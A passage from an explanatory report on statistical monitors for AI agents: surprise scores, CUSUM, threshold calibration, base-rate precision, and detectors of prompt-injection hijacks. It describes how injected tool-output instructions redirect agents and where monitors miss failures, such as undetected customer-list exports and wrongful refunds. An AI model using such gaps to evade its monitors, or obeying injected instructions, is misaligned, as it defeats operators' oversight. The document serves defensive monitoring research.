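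The text score also depended on which model wrote the customer's messages. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but fell to 0.547 when a local open model did, with the agent's settings unchanged. The activation score rose slightly. A text monitor that works well with simulated customers may therefore work less well with real ones. Dubey accepts that activations work better than external measurements where an operator can get them, but only operators who run the model themselves or whose provider exposes its activations can do so.

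### Rebuilding a whole session

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short summary and then tries to rebuild the input from it. If the network is trained only on good sessions, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. One GRU compresses the sequence of steps into 128 numbers, and another rebuilds the sequence. A small separate network converts the user's task into another 128 numbers so that the program can compare the task with the plan.

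Training minimises M + 0.5 R. R is the mean squared error between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. M is a penalty for matching tasks with the wrong plans:

> M = max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1)

Here d is the distance between summaries, and the "other plan" is a plan for a different task. The penalty is zero when a task is at least 1 closer to its own plan than to the other plan. For the refund agent, R could reveal a strange order of calls, while M could reveal a sensible sequence unrelated to the complaint. On validation data, the full system had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for M alone and 0.75 for R alone.

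Advani needed 5,752 good sessions for training and also used failed sessions to set the threshold. GPT-5 created these failures by inserting one to three out-of-place steps into good sessions, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a request about roaming charges. A wrongful refund contains no such step, so the F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on similar synthetic failures are little evidence that the method would catch mistakes of that kind.

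Advani also tested the system on two outside collections of failures and attacks, where recall was 0.86 and 0.92. Neither collection included healthy sessions, so the tests could not measure the false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1. F1 fell from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for sessions of more than ten, which Advani attributes to compressing every session into 128 numbers, whatever its length.

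*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another rebuilding method, which needed only 100 successful sessions. The method models how an agent's internal representations change over a session and scores each step by the squared distance between the real representation and the rebuilt one. It is meant to find the faulty step after a session has failed. It can't serve as a live alarm without changes, because its formulas use each step's position as a fraction of the session's total length, which isn't known until the session ends.

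| Method | What it scores | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition table | Probability of the next tool | Counts from healthy sessions | One table lookup |
| Echo-state network (Dubey) | Scaled forecast error | At least 15 healthy sessions | 1.7 s to fit, about 0.9 ms per step |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the healthy average | Averages and covariances | About a fiftieth of the echo-state network |
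| Activation distance (Naagarajan and Streif) | Distance inside the model | Successful sessions and access to activations | No extra model calls |
| Trajectory Guard (Advani) | Match with the task and rebuilding error | 5,752 good sessions and synthetic failures | 32 ms on a GPU, 161 ms on a CPU |
| Representation path (Yeh and colleagues) | Rebuilding error inside the model | 100 successful sessions and access to internal representations | 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting a language model |

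About 0.7 of Dubey's 0.9 milliseconds goes to computing the measurements. The timings come from different hardware, so only the large differences are informative. Trajectory Guard is far slower than Dubey's network but much faster than the model judges that Advani tested, which took between 557 and 892 milliseconds.

### Using a language model's own forecasts

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so it can score a tool result without any extra training. Xu and colleagues computed the average surprise per token (a word or word fragment):

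> S = −(1/n) ln P(x | c)

Here x is the returned text, n is its number of tokens and c is the context the model has read. Failed calls and many false payment identifiers stood out, but a false order status did not. When Xu and colleagues replaced the real status with another valid one, the difference between the score given the session and the score given only the schema rose in 26 of 46 cases, about what would be expected by chance.

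The false status could still change what the agent did. It changed the most likely next action at 15 points, and at nine of them the new action was one that changes the shop's data. The agent did not switch to a tool that rereads the order at any of the 15 points, whereas 16 of the 28 changes after failed calls led to a reread. The false status was therefore more likely than a failed call to end in a wrong write, even though it barely registered as surprise.

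A live alarm would also perform worse than these results suggest, because Xu and colleagues compared each false result with the true result for the same task, which a live monitor doesn't have. Averaging can hide small falsehoods too. If one false token in a 300-token order record adds 9 nats of surprise, the average rises by only 0.03 nats per token. One fault can also affect the score of the next step. In all 51 tasks where a result followed a failed call, that result looked more surprising, although it was genuine.

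Written forecasts avoid some of these problems because they name the outcome that matters. A recorded session in *EvoBelief* shows how they might work as an alarm. An agent tried to cool a mug while standing across the kitchen from the fridge, and it forecast that the mug would become cool. The environment returned a message that nothing had happened, and the agent used up all 50 of its allowed decisions without recovering. An alarm on the mismatch could have stopped it at the first failed attempt. A second agent, with a learned rule about fridges, correctly forecast that cooling would have no effect from there. It walked to the fridge and finished in ten decisions.

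*EvoBelief* uses such mismatches to learn rules, not to stop sessions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the full system completed 66% of household tasks, compared with 43% for a version in which learned rules could not affect decisions. In another test, the key that opened a door changed without notice halfway through. The failed forecasts led the system to drop its old rule and find a new one. This is good evidence that mismatches can reveal a change in the environment, but neither test measured recall or the false-alarm rate for stopping bad sessions.

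A safety monitor would also have to treat some events differently from *EvoBelief*, which ignores rejected commands and connection failures when it forms hypotheses because they don't show how the environment works. A payment service that keeps dropping the connection, for example, should trigger an alarm for the operator. The forecasts also require at least one extra model call per decision.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate While You Reason*, trained agents to forecast their own tool calls to save time. The system runs the predicted call while the agent is still reasoning, so the result is ready if the agent makes exactly that call. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B predicted 29% of its own calls exactly, including all arguments, while the best of the smaller models from the same family predicted 19%. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score to 61%, and a newer model reached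 66%.

Those rates are high enough to save time but too low for reliable alarms. The best rate for retail customer service was 79%. If misses were independent, an alarm on every miss would go off in about 60% of four-call sessions. The agent completed 71% of its retail tasks, so even if the alarm flagged every failed session, about half of the alarms would be false. A probability for each possible call would work better than a single guess, since it would distinguish a slightly different search phrase from an unexpected refund. Ji and colleagues did not test their forecasts as alarms in either form.

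The training also has the opposite aim to a one-class monitor's. In the main stage, the agent learns to predict the calls in all of its practice sessions, whether they succeeded or failed. An agent that predicted itself perfectly would therefore predict its own habitual mistakes. In one experiment, after training on search questions, Qwen3-4B predicted 50% of its calls in retail service, up from 40%, but its success rate there fell from 36% to 30%.

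### Why an agent's forecast shares its mistakes

If the refund agent misreads a delivery date of 5 June as 5 July, it will forecast "paid" for a refund it shouldn't issue, and the tool will pay it. Comparing the forecast with the result can't reveal the mistake, because the same misreading produced both the plan and the forecast.

The problem is worse when the agent is confident. If it puts 99% on "paid", that result scores 0.01 bits. A more careful agent might be handling a valid refund but be unsure whether the payment will go through. If it puts 80% on "paid", the same result scores 0.32 bits. The lower score makes the confident agent look more reliable, even though it has the wrong date and the careful agent has the right one.

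Recent models are often overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had each model write code for 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that its code was correct. After reviewing the finished code, Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance on average, but only 22% of its solutions worked. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73%, but 35% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61%, but 27% worked.

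Claude's confidence fell during 97% of tasks, but by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed, so the drop was little help in predicting failure. These estimates concern whole tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of a single tool call.

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge the results of single steps. They had eight widely used models act in simulated homes and made some actions fail without an error message, so the failure showed only in the next image or state record. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and often missed setbacks. Their stated confidence still helped separate right judgements from wrong ones, so it may be useful for choosing which steps to check. But an agent that judges whether its own forecast came true may miss the mismatch that should raise the alarm.

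Using a different model as the forecaster may not give an independent prediction. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models, before any code existed, whether each task would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Asking them to look for bugs in the finished code reduced agreement to 44% and raised the accuracy of the shared predictions to 38%.

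An outside statistical model isn't affected by how the agent interprets a particular complaint, but it has less information about the case. A shop could use the agent's knowledge of the case without relying on it to judge how surprising a result is. Before each refund, the agent would give probabilities for four possible replies, "paid", "already refunded", "rejected" and "error", and ordinary code would compute the surprise of the actual reply. This fixed format would rule out vague forecasts such as "the tool will respond".

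The shop could also ask the agent to write down the facts it is basing the refund on. If the agent enters 5 July as the delivery date and the order record says 5 June, code can catch the difference before the refund is paid. The check wouldn't help if the agent had the right date but wrongly decided that the policy allowed an exception, because the order record doesn't contain the correct decision.

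## Setting the alarm threshold

A surprise score raises an alarm only when it exceeds a limit chosen by the operator. The monitor can apply that limit to each step's score or to a running total. The choice matters because some failures produce one very surprising step, while others produce a run of mildly surprising ones.

### Single steps and running totals

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever one step scores above the limit. CUSUM adds up the surprise instead. At each step it adds the new score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and returns to zero if the total would be negative:

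> S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + surprise(t) − allowance)

The total starts at zero in every session, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes the limit. Suppose the shop tries an allowance of 3 bits and a limit of 10 bits, and compares this with a limit of 10 bits on any single step.

| What the agent does | Surprise per step | Single-step limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps repeating an order search | 6.64 bits | No alarm, however long it lasts | 3.64, 7.28, 10.92: alarm on the third repeat |
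| Calls a tool for the first time | 11.97 bits | Alarm | Reaches 8.97: no alarm |
| Issues a run of wrongful direct refunds | 2.00 bits | No alarm | Stays at zero |

CUSUM stops the loop and raises no alarm on the harmless first use of `track_parcel`. It also raises no alarm on a first call to `export_customers`, which has almost the same probability, so the agent could download the whole customer list undetected. The shop could run both rules, or block exports with a fixed rule and use CUSUM only to detect loops. A high total also takes a few steps to fall, so a single repeated search two steps after a parcel lookup would set off the alarm.

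The allowance prevents wrongful refunds from raising the total. An allowance of 3 bits corresponds to a probability of one in eight, so the total rises only when the agent makes a call that a healthy agent would make less often than that. A healthy agent follows one order search in four with a direct refund, so a hundred wrongful refunds would leave the total at zero, and lowering the limit wouldn't help. An allowance below 2 bits would let wrongful refunds add up, but correct direct refunds would add up just as fast.

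Engineers usually choose the allowance based on the size of the change they want to detect. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) sets it halfway between the average score of healthy steps and the average score of bad ones. After an order search, the refund agent's healthy steps average 1.4 bits and a repeated search scores 6.64, so the halfway point is about 4. By the same rule, an allowance of 3 suits a smaller rise to an average of about 4.6 bits. According to the University of the Aegean's lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the halfway rule detects the chosen change fastest for a given false alarm rate. A smaller allowance is better at detecting slight changes but slower to detect large ones.

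### Choosing the limit from a false-alarm budget

The limit of 10 bits in this example is arbitrary. A better method starts from the false-alarm budget. The engineers run the monitor on healthy sessions that they didn't use to build the baseline, and record the highest score in each one because an alarm at any step interrupts the whole session. With a 5% budget, they set the limit so that about 95% of those scores don't exceed it. Dubey sets the limit this way.

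Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, add a small correction. If k of the n held-out sessions would raise an alarm, the limit is acceptable when

> (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

The extra 1 counts the next session, which might score higher than all the others. With 200 held-out sessions and a 5% budget, nine of those sessions may exceed the limit, because adding the next session gives 10/201, which is just under 5%. The limit is therefore the tenth-highest held-out score.

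Scores from a transition table often tie, which can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose 20 of the 200 sessions peak at exactly 3.64 bits because of one repeated search, and only three peak higher. A limit set at the tenth-highest score, 3.64 bits, would flag only the 1.5% of sessions that exceed it. Any lower limit would flag at least 11.5%.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this kind of single limit with *E-valuator* (2025), a more elaborate method that treats each session as a sequential statistical test and updates the evidence at every step. In one experiment, they used scores from a separate checking model to detect wrong answers in step-by-step mathematics. The single limit flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, while the sequential tests caught at least as many but much later.

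The quality of the score mattered more. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the checking model's scores with the solver's own word probabilities, recall fell from above 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm rate near 30%. Few operators would accept that many false alarms, but the comparison suggests that a team with a weak score should improve it before trying a more complicated alarm rule.

### How many healthy sessions a budget needs

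The formula gives a rate of at least 1/(n+1), even if none of the n held-out sessions exceeds the limit, so a small sample can't support a strict budget. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) describes the same minimum rate for anomaly detectors in general. A 5% budget needs at least 19 healthy sessions, and a 1% budget needs 99. The 15 healthy runs that Dubey sets as a minimum can't bring the rate below 6.25%, even if the engineers use all 15 to set the limit.

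These minimums control the false-alarm rate only on average over the samples the engineers might have drawn, so a particular sample can give a higher rate. If they use the highest of 19 scores as the limit, the true rate will exceed 5% whenever all 19 sessions come from the lowest-scoring 95% of healthy traffic, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) recommends using enough sessions to reduce this risk to 5%, which takes 59.

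| False-alarm budget | Healthy sessions needed on average | Healthy sessions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Larger samples still leave some uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that with a 1% target and 1,600 healthy examples, the actual rate can exceed 1.5%.

The sessions also have to be independent. A shop can't learn much about how the agent handles other complaints from sixty sessions about the same batch of cracked kettles. In one of Gao's tests, on a benchmark of web tasks, a monitor that read the agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent healthy examples for setting the limit. That was too few to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms within even a 10% budget, so the procedure set no limit. A shop in the same position should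 collect more sessions before it claims a false-alarm rate.

Even a large enough sample doesn't help if future sessions differ from it. In another of Gao's tests, limits meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Changes to the model, the tools or the tasks can cause much larger errors.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) makes fuller use of scarce data by fitting the monitor and setting its alarm rule on the same sessions, with proven bounds on both false alarms and missed failures. The method trains on both healthy sessions and ones that needed intervention, so it doesn't suit a team with no labelled failures.

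### More steps, more false alarms

A low false-alarm rate per step can produce a high rate per session. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 40 steps is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. To keep the session rate at 5%, the engineers can allow only about 0.13% per step (1 − 0.95^(1/40)). For a refund session with four calls, they could allow 1.3% per step.

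Steps in a real session aren't independent. Xu and colleagues found that a failed call can make the next result look surprising too, even when that result is genuine, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same sessions. Without assuming independence, Gao notes only that the session rate lies between the rate for one step and that rate multiplied by the number of steps, which here is between 1% and 40%. Setting the limit from the highest score in each held-out session avoids this problem, because those sessions already have realistic lengths and clusters of surprise.

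A single limit can still make false alarms more likely in long sessions. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, but the top 1% had at least 1,438. If each call independently had a 0.13% chance of a false alarm, a session with 25 calls would have a 3% chance of at least one, and a session with 1,438 calls would have about an 84% chance.

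The engineers don't know a session's final length while it is running, so they can't use it to choose a limit. They can instead set separate limits for different kinds of task, or let the limit rise as a session continues. Similarly, *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* uses simulations to fit each hospital's CUSUM limit to its patient numbers and mix of risks. The shop could simulate healthy sessions from its transition table to set its limits, although errors in the table would carry over to them.

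For an agent that runs for days, it may be simpler to set a target for the average number of healthy steps between false alarms. Itkin does this for language-model answers, where each token is a step. Limiting false alarms to 1% of answers would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token, because a typical answer has about 120 tokens.

### Alarms at two and three standard deviations

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* describes a simpler method. Operators collect two to four weeks of data, then set a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. AWS also suggests initial limits for particular problems, such as five times the average session's tokens for a reasoning loop and three times the usual rate for a burst of tool calls.

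The waiting period makes sense for measurements that follow a daily or weekly rhythm. CloudWatch, the monitoring service that AWS recommends for this, models hourly, daily and weekly patterns and trains on up to two weeks of data. But waiting a set number of weeks doesn't guarantee enough sessions. After two weeks, an agent with 300 healthy sessions a day would have 4,200, but an agent with three a day would have only 42, fewer than the 59 needed for 95% confidence in a 5% budget.

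The standard-deviation thresholds are harder to justify. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the average, and 0.13% lie more than three above it. If the scores followed that distribution, the critical alert, set at three standard deviations, would go off in about 5% of sessions with 40 independent steps, which fits a 5% false-alarm budget. The warning, set at two, would go off in about 60% of them.

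The refund agent's scores don't follow a normal distribution. After an order search, healthy steps average 1.4 bits with a standard deviation of 0.96, so the warning limit is about 3.3 bits and the critical limit is about 4.3. The only common step above either limit is a repeated search, which scores 6.64 bits and would trigger both alerts. A repeated search follows 1% of healthy order searches, which is about seven times the rate of critical alerts that a normal distribution predicts. Many of these alerts would probably involve customers with two orders.

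Costs can be far more skewed. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median cost was $0.61, the average was $9.70, and the top 1% cost at least $178. That top 1% alone makes the standard deviation at least $17, so a limit three standard deviations above the average would be at least $60. A session that normally costs $0.61 could get stuck in a loop and cost almost 100 times as much before it reached that limit. If cost is roughly proportional to tokens, a limit of five times the average token count would correspond to $48.50. More than 1% of the sessions cost more than that, so this limit would also flag many sessions that were merely long.

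A refund agent's costs would vary less than those of the developers' agents, which were used for many kinds of work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that for the same coding problem, the most expensive of several runs generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Comparing a session with others on similar tasks would remove much of the skew.

The same problem occurs in other fields. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) rejects the three-standard-deviation rule because production data were seldom normally distributed. The most extreme case is from gravitational-wave astronomy. In *Sensitivity Limits and Operational Threshold Calibration for DINOv2-based Gravitational-Wave Glitch Characterization* (2026), a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would have required a threshold of 23.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.7 for normally distributed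 data. The researchers instead set their threshold directly from the observed scores, which was possible because they had 188,142 scores.

*Sense and sensibility*, a paper on control charts, cites Wheeler and Chambers, who showed that limits at three standard deviations contain more than 98% of values even in highly skewed data. A false-alarm rate of up to 2% may be fine for a chart read once a day, but over 40 independent steps, a 2% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 55% of healthy sessions. The paper also says that skew distorts rules based on one or two standard deviations, which is a reason not to use AWS's warning level on skewed data.

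AWS's rule is most useful for averages over many sessions, such as the hourly error rate, because averaging brings the data closer to a normal distribution. For a single session's score, the operator should use the observed quantile.

### Accumulating each channel separately

Dubey's monitor runs a separate CUSUM for each of its three channels and compares the largest total with the limit.

Suppose the refund agent gets stuck in a loop that raises its metadata score by 3 standard deviations at every step and leaves the other two channels at their healthy averages. With an allowance of 1.5, the metadata total grows by 1.5 per step. If the engineers averaged the three channels first, the combined score would rise by only 1, less than the allowance, and the alarm would probably never go off. Averaging works better when a failure shifts every channel slightly, because random variation in the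 channels partly cancels and the engineers can use a smaller allowance.

Using the largest total gives a healthy session three chances to exceed the limit, one per channel. Dubey's method accounts for this by setting the limit from the largest total in each healthy session. If the engineers instead gave each channel its own limit that 5% of healthy sessions exceed, up to 15% of healthy sessions could raise an alarm. The same problem arises if the shop runs CUSUM and a single-step limit together, so it could give each rule half of the allowed false-alarm rate.

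### Failures that end before the alarm

CUSUM takes time to accumulate evidence. Each repeat in the refund agent's loop adds 3.64 bits, so reaching the limit of 10 bits takes three repeats (10/3.64, rounded up). A limit of 7 bits would catch the loop on the second repeat, but it would also trigger an alarm if the agent looked up a customer's three orders one after another.

In long sessions, a high limit adds relatively little delay. Itkin shows that when each step's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in a bad session to its probability in a healthy one, false alarms become exponentially rarer as the limit rises, while the delay grows only in proportion to the limit. Each extra bit on the limit roughly halves the frequency of false alarms. If a bad step adds 3.64 bits, that extra bit delays the alarm by about a quarter of a step.

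Itkin tested several monitors on 2,700 language-model texts, 943 of which contained invented claims, and allowed one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens on average. In theory, the best possible monitor would need about 1.3 tokens to detect the onset of an invented claim. The best monitors tested took 11 to 13 tokens on the onsets they caught, compared with 31 for a simple model that scored each token separately. Every monitor missed more than two thirds of the onsets. Most of the gain in speed came from scoring individual tokens better, and only about a quarter came from accumulating scores across tokens.

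Accumulation seems to help more the longer a failure lasts. In Dubey's sessions with injected failures, the recurrent monitor's recall exceeded the memoryless Mahalanobis monitor's by 0.09 when at most three steps followed the onset, by 0.14 when four to eight did, and by 0.40 when nine or more did.

Many failures don't last that long. Dubey's monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at a 5% budget on AFTraj-2K, an outside benchmark of about 2,300 coding, mathematics and general agent sessions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who present the benchmark in *AgentForesight*, define the onset as the earliest step whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. They inserted an error at a known step in some sessions. In others, several language models voted on where the failure began, so those onsets are estimates.

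After removing sessions shorter than four steps, Dubey had 1,111 healthy sessions and 771 failures. When at least nine steps followed the onset, the recurrent monitor caught 51% of the failures, compared with 17% for the Mahalanobis monitor. Only 53 failures had that many steps after the onset, so even catching all of them would have given a recall of 6.9%. Neither monitor caught any of the 61% of failures that ended within three steps of the onset.

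The monitor still reached an AUROC of 0.745 because a failure usually scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy session. But a failure had to score higher than about 95% of healthy sessions to raise an alarm, and most of these failures ended before their totals could get that high. On ATBench, another outside benchmark, the same monitor caught 31% of the unsafe sessions, although its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779. Hennhöfer and Preisach found similar gaps in simulations, where detectors with equal AUROC differed in recall by tens of percentage points. An operator should therefore compare monitors by their recall at the budget they will use.

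The AFTraj-2K result may be optimistic for live traffic. Zhang and colleagues kept a successful session only if every tool call was valid and a language model judged each step consistent with its goal. Ordinary successful sessions are messier, so the threshold would probably have to be higher to keep false alarms at 5%.

CUSUM has time to detect the refund agent's loop because every repeated search makes the session longer. After a wrongful refund, the agent usually makes only one more call, to send the email, so CUSUM doesn't have enough time to detect the error. By then the shop has already paid.

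## How many alarms are false when failures are rare

A 5% false-alarm budget limits the share of healthy sessions that raise an alarm, but not the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how many sessions go wrong.

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are bad, a base rate of 0.1%. With a recall of 80%, the monitor flags 8 of the bad sessions. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 healthy ones. Only 8 of about 508 alarms are true, a precision of 1.6%. The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

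> precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are both bad and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are healthy and flagged. The monitor in the earlier 250-session test had a precision of 75% only because a fifth of those sessions were bad. If only 0.1% of sessions were bad, its precision would be 1.2%.

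| Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 5% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 8 | 8 | 50% |

Catching every failure would barely raise the share of true alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% while recall stayed at 80%, but a stricter alarm threshold usually misses more failures.

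Setting the limit for a budget of 0.08% also takes more data. The method in the previous section would require at least 1,249 healthy sessions, or about 3,750 for 95% confidence. The shop handles that many in a day, but 3,750 unchecked sessions would include about four bad ones. If those had the highest scores, they would push the limit above the scores of the sessions it was meant to catch, so someone has to read the top-scoring sessions before setting the limit.

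Recall divided by the false-alarm rate is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of a failure. Here the factor is 16, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to 16:999. On AFTraj-2K, Dubey's monitor caught 4.8% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, a factor of about 1, so an alarm would have given the operator almost no information.

### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to computer security. Its example is a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion leaves traces in about ten records, so only about 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2%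 of its alarms would be true.

Axelsson also doubted that people would keep responding to a detector if half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most would already distrust such a detector. When he compared published detectors with his requirement, the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best detectors of known attack patterns came close to meeting it. The anomaly results all came from one 1993 study, so they are weak evidence about anomaly detection in general.

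The same formula applies to agents, but the required false-alarm rate depends on what the operator counts, such as sessions or individual calls. The shop counts whole sessions, so its base rate is 50 times Axelsson's and it can tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate. If it scored each call separately, the base rate would drop, because a bad session might contain only one bad call among four.

The base rate also depends on which failures the monitor is meant to catch. In the retail tests by Ji and colleagues, the agent completed 71% of its tasks. If 29% of sessions failed, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 87%. Axelsson's problem is therefore mild for ordinary mistakes that an agent makes often, but severe for rare events such as an attacker taking control of the agent. A monitor can have good precision across all failures and still have very poor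 precision for the rare ones.

Serious misbehaviour seems to be rare in at least one large deployment. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months, and SecurityBrief reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) puts the share OpenAI escalated for review at between 0.001% and 0.01%. These figures cover only what the monitor flagged, so they leave out any failures it missed.

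A small change in the assumed base rate can change whether a monitor seems useful. *StepShield* (2026) calculates precision for a test set in which 8.1% of sessions contain rogue behaviour, a rate it describes as realistic. At that rate, a model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-alarm rate has a precision of 60%. At the shop's base rate of 0.1%, the same judge would have a precision of 1.7%.

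### Detectors of hijacked agents

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki measured the effect on detectors built for agents. They studied prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns and the agent follows them. They first audited eleven published evaluations. In test sets that contained both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the set, and no evaluation varied that share. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

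Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, then ran their own tests on two collections of sessions. They had a language model write the first, which has 12,536 sessions in five fields, including email, banking and medicine, and 5,536 of these sessions contain a successful attack. The second comes from AgentDojo and consists of 2,294 hijacked and 392 healthy recorded runs of five commercial models.

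The simplest detector was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of features converted into a probability. It used ten measures of behaviour, such as session length and the number of different tools used. A second version added the number of calls to each tool. A small GRU, which is a sequence model, also used the order of the calls, and a text classifier used the full text of the session. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that instructs a model to judge whether each action serves the user's request.

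Each trained detector used a threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, with no later adjustment. AlignmentCheck used its own published decision rule. Recall and false alarms were measured on the AgentDrift test set, which had 831 attacked sessions and 825 healthy ones. Because about half of those sessions were attacked, the precision formula was used to calculate the results for a 2% attack rate.

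| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
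| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The detector with behaviour and tool counts raises about 12 false alarms for every true one, even though many papers would present its AUROC as a success. The sequence model's AUROC is only slightly higher, but it raises about three false alarms for every true one because its false-alarm rate is less than a quarter of the first detector's. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the first detector's precision would be 0.4%.

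A stricter threshold would improve these figures but lower recall. A weighted average of precision over all thresholds was still only 23% for the detector with tool counts and 38% for the sequence model, so the choice of threshold explains only part of the problem.

The text classifier's perfect score comes from the way the data were made. "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary healthy sessions in the training data, but in only 5% of the attacked ones. The classifier had learned many such patterns from the model that wrote the sessions, and it did no better than chance on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which needs no training, worked there, but at a 2% attack rate only 10% of its alarms would be correct with Llama and 32% with Claude.

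### Unusual but legitimate sessions

The false-alarm rate is an average over all healthy sessions, but some are much more likely than others to raise an alarm. AgentDrift includes 1,500 hard negatives, which are legitimate sessions that look suspicious. In one, a user asks for a summary of an email thread. One email contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Both details could come from an attack, but the audit address belongs to the user's company and the agent sends the summary only to the colleagues the user named.

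The detector with behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary healthy sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its precision at a 2% attack rate would therefore be 11.7% if all healthy sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table applies when 27% of healthy sessions are hard negatives, the share that happened to be in the test set.

Language models have similar trouble. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a model judge to screen their data and found that it misclassified the hard negatives. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searching security logs for attacks often flagged harmless activity because it had odd names or came in high volume.

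The mix of sessions can also change overnight. Suppose 10% of the shop's healthy sessions are unusual, and the monitor flags 23% of those and 3% of the rest, for an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. When the manufacturer recalls the kettle, unusual sessions become half of the healthy sessions. The false-alarm rate rises to 13%, and the shop gets about 1,300 false alarms that day instead of 500, with no change to the monitor or the number of failures.

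Alarms about attacks that the agent resists are harder to classify as true or false. The same detector flagged 21.8% of sessions in which the agent read an injected instruction and refused to follow it. Abbasi and colleagues left these sessions out of the precision figures. A team that wants to stop harm would count these alarms as false, but a security team might want to know about the attempted attacks.

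### Monitors without labels

The trained detectors learned from thousands of labelled attacks, and AlignmentCheck is a model judge, so none of these detectors is a pure surprise monitor. Their results are only indirect evidence about one-class monitors, but they give little reason to expect better precision from them.

In statistical theory, the score that catches the most failures at a given false-alarm rate is the probability of the observed behaviour in bad sessions divided by its probability in healthy ones. A detector with labelled attacks can estimate both probabilities, but a one-class monitor can estimate only the second. The refund agent's monitor therefore gives about 12 bits to both a first parcel lookup and an export of the customer list. Labelled failures could show that exports are common in attacks and parcel lookups aren't.

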